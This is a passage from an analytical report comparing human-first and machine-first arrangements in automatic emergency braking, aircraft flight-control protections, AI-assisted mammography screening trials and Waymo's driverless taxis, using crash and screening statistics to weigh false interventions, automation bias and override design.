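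- Tesla, from February 2022. NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, and the count reached 758 within a few months. Owners described sudden braking at motorway speed with Autopilot or adaptive cruise control on. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries when it opened the case.

The Nissan and Honda cases are therefore evidence about backstops, and the Tesla case is mainly evidence about partial automation. The two kinds of braking aren't always easy to distinguish, because AEB can activate while cruise control is on, and a driver may not know which system braked.

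At the start, Honda had one complaint for every 6,100 cars and Tesla had one for every 1,200. These numbers can't show how often either system brakes needlessly, because most owners never complain to a regulator and news coverage prompts others to.

Phantom braking usually does harm by causing the car behind to hit the one that braked. The PARTS and UMTRI studies would tend to undercount this harm because they used being hit from behind as their control crash. The insurance data and the Texas study would include these crashes, and both still showed a benefit. So phantom braking doesn't seem to cancel out these systems' overall benefit, although one manufacturer's system could be much worse than average.

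NHTSA's rule for automatic emergency braking (AEB) includes two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h (50 mph). The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. In either test, the software may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, roughly a quarter of what a car can do on a dry road.

These tests should catch a system that reacts to every metal plate, but a handful of track runs can't show that false interventions are rare enough. Real emergencies are so rare that the acceptable rate of false interventions is tiny. The rule's demanding no-contact tests also push carmakers to make their systems brake earlier, which makes false interventions more likely. Records of every AEB activation from cars on the road would be a much better check.

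### Airbus's protections and Qantas 72

Since the 1980s, Airbus has built airliners on the principle that a pilot should not always be able to override the software. On the A320 and A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they block commands that would stall the aircraft, overstress it or roll it too far. A pilot can't override these protections by pulling harder on the stick.

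Airbus pilots train with the protections and use them deliberately. For instance, a pilot can escape from terrain ahead by pulling the stick fully back and relying on the computers to prevent a stall. If too many sensors fail, the protections turn off and the cockpit displays show that they have. The software has more formal authority than MCAS had, but pilots know what it will do.

The protections can still fail. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down, and again less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, and many had not been wearing seat belts.

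The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors. One of the units that process their signals had begun to send brief false spikes. The flight computers compared all three values, and when one jumped, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost every pattern of spikes. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. They did, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

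The captain pulled back on the stick, which had no effect at first, but regained control within seconds. Australian investigators knew of no other case like it in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

Qantas 72 had more redundant sensors than the 737 MAX and better-informed pilots, and the false commands were short. It also had much more height in which to recover than the Lion Air aircraft, which was at about 5,900 feet when its final descent began. Better design therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in outcome.

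### What makes an override tolerable

These cases suggest five things to check: how long a false intervention can last, how much it can do, how many sensors have to agree to trigger it, whether the human knows about it, and whether the human can overcome it.

| | AEB | MCAS as first certified | MCAS after repair | Airbus protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a second or two | Repeats without limit | One activation per event | As long as the danger seems to last |
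| Authority | Up to full braking | Enough to overpower the elevators | Less than the elevators | Overrides the stick |
| Sensors | Often radar confirmed by a camera | One | Two that must agree | Three, compared |
| Visibility | In the manual, usually with a warning | Absent from manuals and training | In manuals and training | Central to pilots' training |
| Can the human win? | Usually, with the accelerator | Only by trimming repeatedly or cutting off electric trim | Yes, with the column | Not with the stick |

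Redundant sensors make false interventions less frequent, and the other four mostly limit the harm when a false intervention happens. A designer who relies on redundancy alone assumes that nobody has overlooked a case like the 1.2-second gap, but Qantas 72 shows that even a carefully built comparison can miss one.

Duration and authority are probably the most important of the five, because limits on them work even if the human does nothing. A driver whose car mistakenly brakes for a bridge may be confused for a second, but the braking ends anyway. Visibility and the ability to override the system help only if the person understands what is happening in time. On the MAX, pilots could in principle override MCAS by flipping two switches, but this was little help to those who didn't recognise the problem or had lost the means of undoing what MCAS had already done.

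The Airbus design shows that the human doesn't strictly need final authority, provided that the software is reliable and the human understands it. But a driver may never read the car's manual, let alone train regularly in a simulator as airline pilots do, so a car that overrules its driver would have to meet a higher standard on the other four counts.

Toyota's Guardian would be harder to make tolerable than automatic emergency braking (AEB). A false swerve can put the car into another vehicle's path, while false braking keeps it in its lane. The gradual blending that racing drivers preferred in the simulator would also make interventions longer and less obvious. Guardian would therefore need better sensing than AEB and a limit on how far it can push against a driver who resists.

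### Should an override be easy to defeat?

A human who resists the software may be correcting its error or making the mistake it was designed to prevent. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric trim from moving the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing bypassed that cut-off for MCAS because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. A driver can override many automatic emergency braking systems by flooring the accelerator. This helps if the system brakes unnecessarily, but not if the driver has mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

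Whether easy cancellation helps depends mainly on how harmful a false intervention is. Take the invented emergency brake from the previous section, in the version that brakes for one in a million harmless objects. Over ten million miles, it brakes correctly 50 times, preventing 50 crashes, and needlessly 100 times, causing two crashes. Suppose drivers can easily cancel the braking, and they cancel 80 of the false interventions and 5 of the correct ones. Cancelling prevents 1.6 crashes but allows 5 that the brake would have prevented, so the drivers would be safer if they couldn't cancel.

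If 10 percent of false interventions caused a crash instead of 2 percent, cancelling would prevent 8 crashes and still lead to the same 5, so drivers would be safer with the ability to cancel. The break-even point in this example is about 6 percent. For MCAS as first certified, where a false activation could destroy the aircraft, a way to cancel it immediately was clearly worth having.

In the first example, a driver who switches the system off for good avoids two crashes but loses its protection against 50. People don't weigh it up like this, because they feel every false intervention but seldom know about the crashes the system prevented. Many drivers seem to have switched off lane departure prevention, probably for this reason.

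A good compromise is to make a single intervention easy to cancel but the whole system hard to disable. The United Nations standard for AEB comes close because the driver can interrupt the braking with one action but can't switch the system off permanently. MCAS was almost the opposite. Pilots could cancel one activation by trimming, but doing so triggered another five seconds later, and the only lasting remedy also disabled their electric trim.

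NHTSA's rule bans a dedicated off switch, which protects drivers who would have disabled a system that works well. But once the rule takes effect, a driver whose car keeps braking needlessly at the same bridge will have no such switch. The rule therefore depends on false interventions being rare, and its two track tests can't establish that.

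## Who should read a mammogram first, the radiologist or the AI?

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also share their work with software, and researchers have tested several ways of dividing that work in studies of tens of thousands of women. Screening programmes offer healthy women a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, every year or two, and nearly all the results are normal.

In many European countries two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version, in which the two radiologists work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Elsewhere a third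 radiologist often settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. At the 12 German sites in the study, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, and about six turned out to have cancer.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are the nearest equivalent to crashes that neither driver nor backup prevented, but many of them aren't mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms from 119 such cases in Switzerland. Even in hindsight, they saw signs of cancer in only 37.

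A second reader helps, but less than one might expect. In the Danish data behind *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader found 637 of every 1,000 cancers and double reading with arbitration found 739, a net gain equal to 28 percent of the cancers the first reader missed. If the two readers were equally good and their errors were independent, the pair would have missed about 13 percent of cancers. Double reading missed 26 percent, probably in large part because some cancers were impossible to see.

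### Where the software can go

| Role of the software | What happens | Nearest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | The radiologist sees what the software finds suspicious, either while reading or afterwards | A collision warning, if the marks come afterwards |
| Alert after reading | The software speaks up only if the radiologist has called a very suspicious scan normal | Automatic emergency braking (AEB), except that the human still decides |
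| Independent reader | The software replaces one of the two radiologists, and humans settle disagreements | None |
| Triage | The software decides whether one or two radiologists read the scan | Partial automation, loosely |
| Clearing scans alone | The software calls low-risk scans normal and no human looks at them | A driverless car that operates only in easy conditions |

The terms primary and backstop fit some of these roles poorly. Someone has to control a car continuously, but each mammogram is a separate job that two readers can each do completely. An independent reader examines every scan in full, so it is neither the primary nor a backstop. If neither reader can see the other's opinion, the reading order doesn't matter.

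Triage also doesn't fit neatly into either design. The software acts first, but a radiologist still reads every scan and makes the decision. Triage resembles partial automation in only one way: the radiologist knows the software's assessment before starting, and so may look less carefully.

### The machine backstop that didn't help

Radiologists used software to back up their own reading long before modern AI. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* traces computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, back to the mid-1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it, and by 2010 radiologists were using CAD on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

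Formally, CAD was a human-first design. The FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before they saw CAD's marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Double reading isn't standard in the United States, so CAD was often the only second opinion.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) didn't work well. After seven American facilities adopted it between 1998 and 2002, their biopsies per mammogram rose by about 20 percent, while the cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms went from 4.15 to 4.20. Researchers later compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD found a significantly lower share of cancers with it.

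The reason is probably false alarms. Commercial CAD systems average one or two false marks per case. Before adopting CAD, the radiologists at those seven facilities missed about one cancer per 1,000 mammograms, so they would have had to dismiss one or two thousand false marks for each missed cancer CAD could show them. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks. A radiologist who has just dismissed several hundred marks is likely to dismiss the next one too. Emergency braking has the same base-rate problem, except that its false alarms stop the car instead of wearing down a person's attention.

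An English trial had a better result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) covered 31,057 women at three centres, most of whose mammograms were read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. Double reading found 87.7 percent of the cancers, and the single reader with CAD found 87.2 percent but recalled slightly more women (3.9 percent, against 3.4). This is hard to reconcile with the American results. If a second radiologist improves detection, and CAD improved it as much, CAD should have helped in the United States too. The American comparisons weren't randomised, as the English trial was, so unmeasured differences between facilities might explain some of the gap. Radiologists in a trial may also pay more attention to CAD's marks than they would in ordinary work.

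Newer software seems to do better in much the same role. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The history of CAD shows that putting the human first achieves little if the backstop raises too many false alarms, but it isn't a reason to reject machine backstops.

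### MASAI: software that decides how many people look

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

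In the AI group, the software read each scan first and scored it from 1 to 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. It also marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist then read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. About 90 percent of scans went to a single radiologist, so 1,000 scans needed roughly 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. That accounts for nearly all of the 44 percent drop in reading that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

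| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether interval cancers would become more common once most scans had only one human reader. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. They estimated a 12 percent decrease, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore narrowly met this standard, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the raw counts (82 interval cancers against 93), but a gap that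 small could easily be chance.

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers, a statistically significant increase, but it is less clear how much the women benefited. Going by the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since some would have kept growing until the next screening or later. But others may never have harmed the woman, and in those cases treatment can only hurt her.

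The same doubt applies to the improvement in sensitivity. If screening had detected only 262 cancers in the AI group, as it did in the control group, and the AI group had still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76 percent instead of 80.5 percent. The two methods were about equal on interval cancers, which are the better measure of what screening missed.

An about equal result is still good, because radiologists did a little over half as many readings with the AI method. For nine scans in ten, the software in effect replaced a second radiologist.

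MASAI doesn't show that software should go first, though, because no group in the trial had radiologists read the scans before the software did. The software also both triaged scans and marked the images, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Triage could change how radiologists judge a scan. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that readers may unconsciously shift their threshold when they know a batch contains more cancers than usual.

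### AITIC: scans that no radiologist sees

In MASAI, a human looked at every mammogram. The AITIC trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, tested what would happen without that rule. It was published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the details.

The trial applied two methods to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists then read the rest with AI support.

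| | AI method | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with no human reader | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

With the AI method, radiologists' reading fell by 63.6 percent, while cancer detection and recalls each rose by about 15 percent. The researchers had set a 5 percent limit on the increase in recalls, so the method failed that part of the trial, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. Per 1,000 women, the AI method recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. About 13 percent of recalled women had cancer under either method.

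The trial found 252 cancers. The AI method found 54 that double reading missed, and missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, the software had cleared 11 as low risk, so no radiologist would have looked at them under that method. The software sent the other 13 scans on to radiologists, who read them with AI support and didn't find the cancer.

If no human had read the scans that the AI cleared, 11 women's cancers would have been missed, or about one in every 1,800 of those scans. Finding them by double reading took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* puts a typical reading at 30 to 60 seconds, so each of these cancers took radiologists 30 to 60 hours to find. On the scans that the AI method kept for humans, radiologists made about 100 readings for each cancer they found. A programme short of radiologists could probably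 save more lives by using those hours elsewhere.

In the trial, double reading ran alongside the AI and found those women's cancers. A programme that adopted the AI method wouldn't have that backup, and would learn of such cancers only when they caused symptoms or showed up at a later screening. We also can't tell from the trial how many cancers both methods missed, because each woman went through both and any interval cancer would be a miss for both. Nine of the 11 cancers the AI cleared were on tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles, so the software may be less safe to use alone on those scans.

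### Does it matter which reader the software replaces?

In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Danish researchers Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) ran an AI system on 249,402 old mammograms for which they already knew the radiologists' decisions and which patients later developed cancer. They then simulated three screening programmes.

| What the software does | Change in sensitivity | Change in readings |
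|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | No clear difference | −48.8% |
| Replaces the second reader | −1.58 percentage points | −48.7% |
| Decides low-risk and high-risk scans alone, leaving the rest to two radiologists | +1.33 percentage points | −49.7% |

The software used the same threshold whether it replaced the first or the second reader. Screening with the software as the second reader missed about 30 more of the 2,033 cancers than ordinary double reading did.

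This result has little to do with reading order, so it doesn't show that the software should go first. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* notes that in Denmark the more experienced radiologist usually reads second. The second readers in this sample were also more accurate, so replacing them with the software removed the better human reader. If the more experienced radiologists had read first, the result would presumably have been reversed. In practice, this means it is better to replace the less accurate reader, whether that reader goes first or second.

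The simulation also leaves out any change in human behaviour, because the radiologists had made their decisions years earlier without AI and couldn't rely on it too much or be annoyed by it. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* quotes the team's warning about this. The third programme did best, but Danish guidelines don't allow software to replace both readers.

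ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested the independent-reader design in live screening. The radiologists couldn't see the AI's results. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval: no difference to 9 percent more). The AI alone found 2 percent fewer than two radiologists (confidence interval: 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more). If the AI alone can come that close to two radiologists, it is hard to call it just a backup to one.

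Denmark has since begun using AI in real screening. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and the reading workload fell by a third.

### An alert that waits for the radiologist

The closest thing to AEB in these studies is the "safety net" that Eisemann and colleagues studied in PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women in Germany between 2021 and 2023. The radiologist reads the scan with no marks on it. If the radiologist calls it normal but the software classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert shows the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert.

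Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software flagged 3,959 scans as suspicious enough for an alert. In many of those cases the radiologist had already noticed something, so only 2,233 alerts appeared. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, recalled 541 women and diagnosed 204 cancers. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas the old CAD systems made a thousand or more false marks per missed cancer. The alerts also appeared on fewer than 1 percent of scans, so each one is worth taking seriously.

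Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because every scan also had a second reader, who might have caught some of them. The researchers also don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

PRAIM's software had another feature, which in effect made the radiologist the backup. Before anyone read the scans, the software tagged 57 percent of them as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

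The tag may have made radiologists careless, but the data don't settle the question. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. The comparison group, which read without the AI viewer, found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The AI group's lower rate is consistent with the tag leading people to overlook cancers. But the cancer counts are very small, and both groups sent about 5 percent of tagged scans for discussion, so the AI group doesn't seem to have been dismissing them automatically. Some radiologists in the comparison group could also see the tags in the list before choosing how to read a scan.

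Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. These figures need more caution than MASAI's because PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to clear the tagged scans, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, so more of the cancers ended up in the comparison group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the statistical correction for this habit more than doubled the relative difference. The correction seems reasonable and held up in several checks, but the result depends on it. Some of the team worked for Vara, which makes the software.

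More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, wasn't statistically significant.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study, GEMINI, that used AI even more strictly as a backup. Two radiologists read each scan and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. A panel of two or three senior readers looked again only if the radiologists had decided against a recall and the AI had flagged the scan for one. This design can't bias the original readers towards the AI's result, but it adds work, because humans do all the usual reading plus the panel's reviews. A much larger British trial, EDITH, is meant to include nearly 700,000 women, according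 to the government's announcement in February 2025.

### When the software is wrong

The main risk of letting a radiologist see the AI's answer first is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Experiments suggest that this bias can be severe.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which presumably built up some trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

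| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones hurting. Choosing the wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

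Later experiments in other settings had mixed results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the harmless cases as unremarkable without the AI, and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists followed the AI's wrong estimate when deciding what should be done for the patient in 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly. Asking radiologists for an independent rating first may therefore not be enough if they can see the AI's answer when they make the decision.

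Automation bias this strong is compatible with AI's good results in MASAI. One reason is that 30 percent of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main test were wrong. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out to about 71 percent. If only 2 percent of suggestions were wrong, it would be just under 82 percent, even if the radiologists were just as easily misled by wrong suggestions. MASAI's results also already include the effect of any automation bias the radiologists had, just as the crash figures for AEB include the effect of any carelessness it causes in drivers.

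That average may hide a problem, because the software is wrong much more than 2 percent of the time on scans with cancer. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the scans of the other 13 percent, knowing that the software had scored them as lower risk. Automation bias could hurt the women with those cancers most. MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that any such harm didn't outweigh the benefits elsewhere.

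### What screening has that driving lacks

Screening mammograms and supervising an automated car both involve looking for something rare among many normal cases, and in both, a person who knows that the software is usually right may stop looking carefully. But radiologists have more time. If a radiologist and the software disagree, someone else can look at the scan the next day. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the scans that the software rated most suspicious. A driver whose car is heading for a stopped vehicle might have eight seconds to react, without anyone to consult.

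The extra time also makes false alarms less harmful. A radiologist usually spends a minute or two on a false alert on a mammogram, and a healthy woman is recalled only if humans agree with it. AEB has to act on its own alarm, so if only one alarm in 11 were correct, the car would brake unnecessarily for the other ten.

A screening programme can also easily hide the AI's opinion until the radiologist has finished. This keeps the two readings independent, and in Cymek's experiments, blinding avoided the loss of effort that appeared when inspectors could see each other's marks. Vehicle automation can't use the same safeguard, because a supervising driver can tell that the car is steering itself.

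Screening programmes can also measure how often radiologists and AI are wrong. AITIC could put the same scan through both methods, and most of the dangerous misses come to light within two years of a screening. Vehicle researchers can't send the same driver towards the same stopped lorry twice, once as the machine's backup and once with the machine as backup. But the screening measurements go out of date when the mammograms or the software change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers ran Google's AI in the background at 12 British sites and had to reset its threshold because the mammograms differed so much from earlier ones. A newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the Norwegian screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent, so a rule about who reads which scans may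 need checking again after every update.

Cars have one advantage over mammography, because a driver's eyes and a car's radar gather different information, while the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. If a tumour doesn't show up on that image, neither will find it, whichever reads first.

The success of software-first screening depends on conditions that a car doesn't have, so it is weak evidence for software-first driving. These trials also don't show that software-first is the best order for screening, because none of them randomised the order. A programme could do that fairly easily by showing radiologists the AI's opinion before they read a random half of the scans and after they read the rest, with the same software and the same number of readers for both.

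## Does it make sense to keep the human in front once the machine is better?

The case for a human driver with a machine as backup is strong only while the two drive about equally well. If the software is much better, it has to catch most of the human's errors for the car to be as safe as it would be with the software driving alone.

Suppose a person has four crashes per million miles and the software has one. A guardian backing up the person would have to prevent three of every four crashes to match the software driving alone. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of one type of crash. A guardian could prevent more crashes by intervening earlier and more often, but one that corrected every mistake would in effect be driving.

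That objection is slightly overstated. Such a guardian would need all the skills of a driver, but crashes are rare, so it could let the person drive for most of a trip. The bigger problem is that a guardian, like AEB, can't act early without interfering with drivers who are in control, so the same software will probably prevent fewer crashes as a guardian than as the driver.

### How much better are driverless cars?

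*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, is the best independent comparison of Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, when Waymo's taxis drove about 50 million driverless miles and people drove about 222 billion miles.

The raw crash counts weren't comparable. Federal rules made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The team read the description of each driverless-car incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

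The team started with 1,692 records from several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Removing those that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving left 736. The team judged 22 percent of these to be police-reportable. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the comparison uses Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
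|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The judgements were subjective, but mistakes in them are unlikely to explain the gap. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. For mistakes to explain that difference, the team would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 real crashes.

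The result varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, based on few crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Empty trips don't affect the 68 percent figure for all crashes.

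Comparing Waymo's software with people who have AEB is more useful for this report's question. Using being hit from behind as the control, as the AEB studies do, gives Waymo a figure of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, an 85 percent reduction. PARTS found a 49 percent reduction for AEB. On these figures, people with AEB would hit the vehicle in front more than three times as often as Waymo's software does. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different roads and drivers, and Waymo's 64 crashes presumably include very few of this type.

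Waymo publishes newer figures from a larger sample, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. The largest improvement was at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers.

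Waymo is assessing its own product, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the analysis. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that increase, the 82 percent reduction would still be about 74 percent. The record is too short to compare deaths alone, because at the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, people driving the same distance would have had about three.

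### Mistakes that the averages hide

Neither comparison includes human driving on freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's cars have had trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

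*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, effective 11 November. Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The company also stopped driving on freeways elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets.

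The ban seems reasonable even though nobody was hurt. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, so the DMV had evidence that the earlier fix hadn't worked. But the incidents don't show that Waymo is more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. That comparison would require crash rates for both.

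They do show that people and software fail differently. One person's mistake usually doesn't spread to other drivers, but every car in a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake, as three cars did at Burlingame. Software can therefore be much safer than people on average and still be worse at a particular task.

Stopping for school buses may be another such task. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software because of this problem. The following month, one of its cars in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children, but passed it after a human told the software there was no reason to stop.

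### What the remote staff do

A driverless Waymo has no one inside to take over. The company employs remote assistants, but they don't watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The software contacts them when it needs more information, and it can reject their answers.

A remote assistant might check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo said in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that these requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions in real time, which the software handles by itself. Assistants take seconds to answer, on average. They also help after crashes. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

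These assistants are more like advisers, neither primary nor backstop in the sense used here. An adviser who responds only when the software requests help can't correct a mistake the software hasn't detected.

A person consulted by the software can also give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the Austin incident of 12 January. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so people at the scene did no better than the remote assistant.

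These are preliminary findings about a single incident, and assistants may prevent far more mistakes than they cause. Outsiders can't check whether they do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

### The rise and decline of human-computer chess teams

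Chess players had to work out what a human could add to a stronger machine long before carmakers did. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs using several ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that weak players who used computers well could beat a strong computer alone or a strong player who used one badly.

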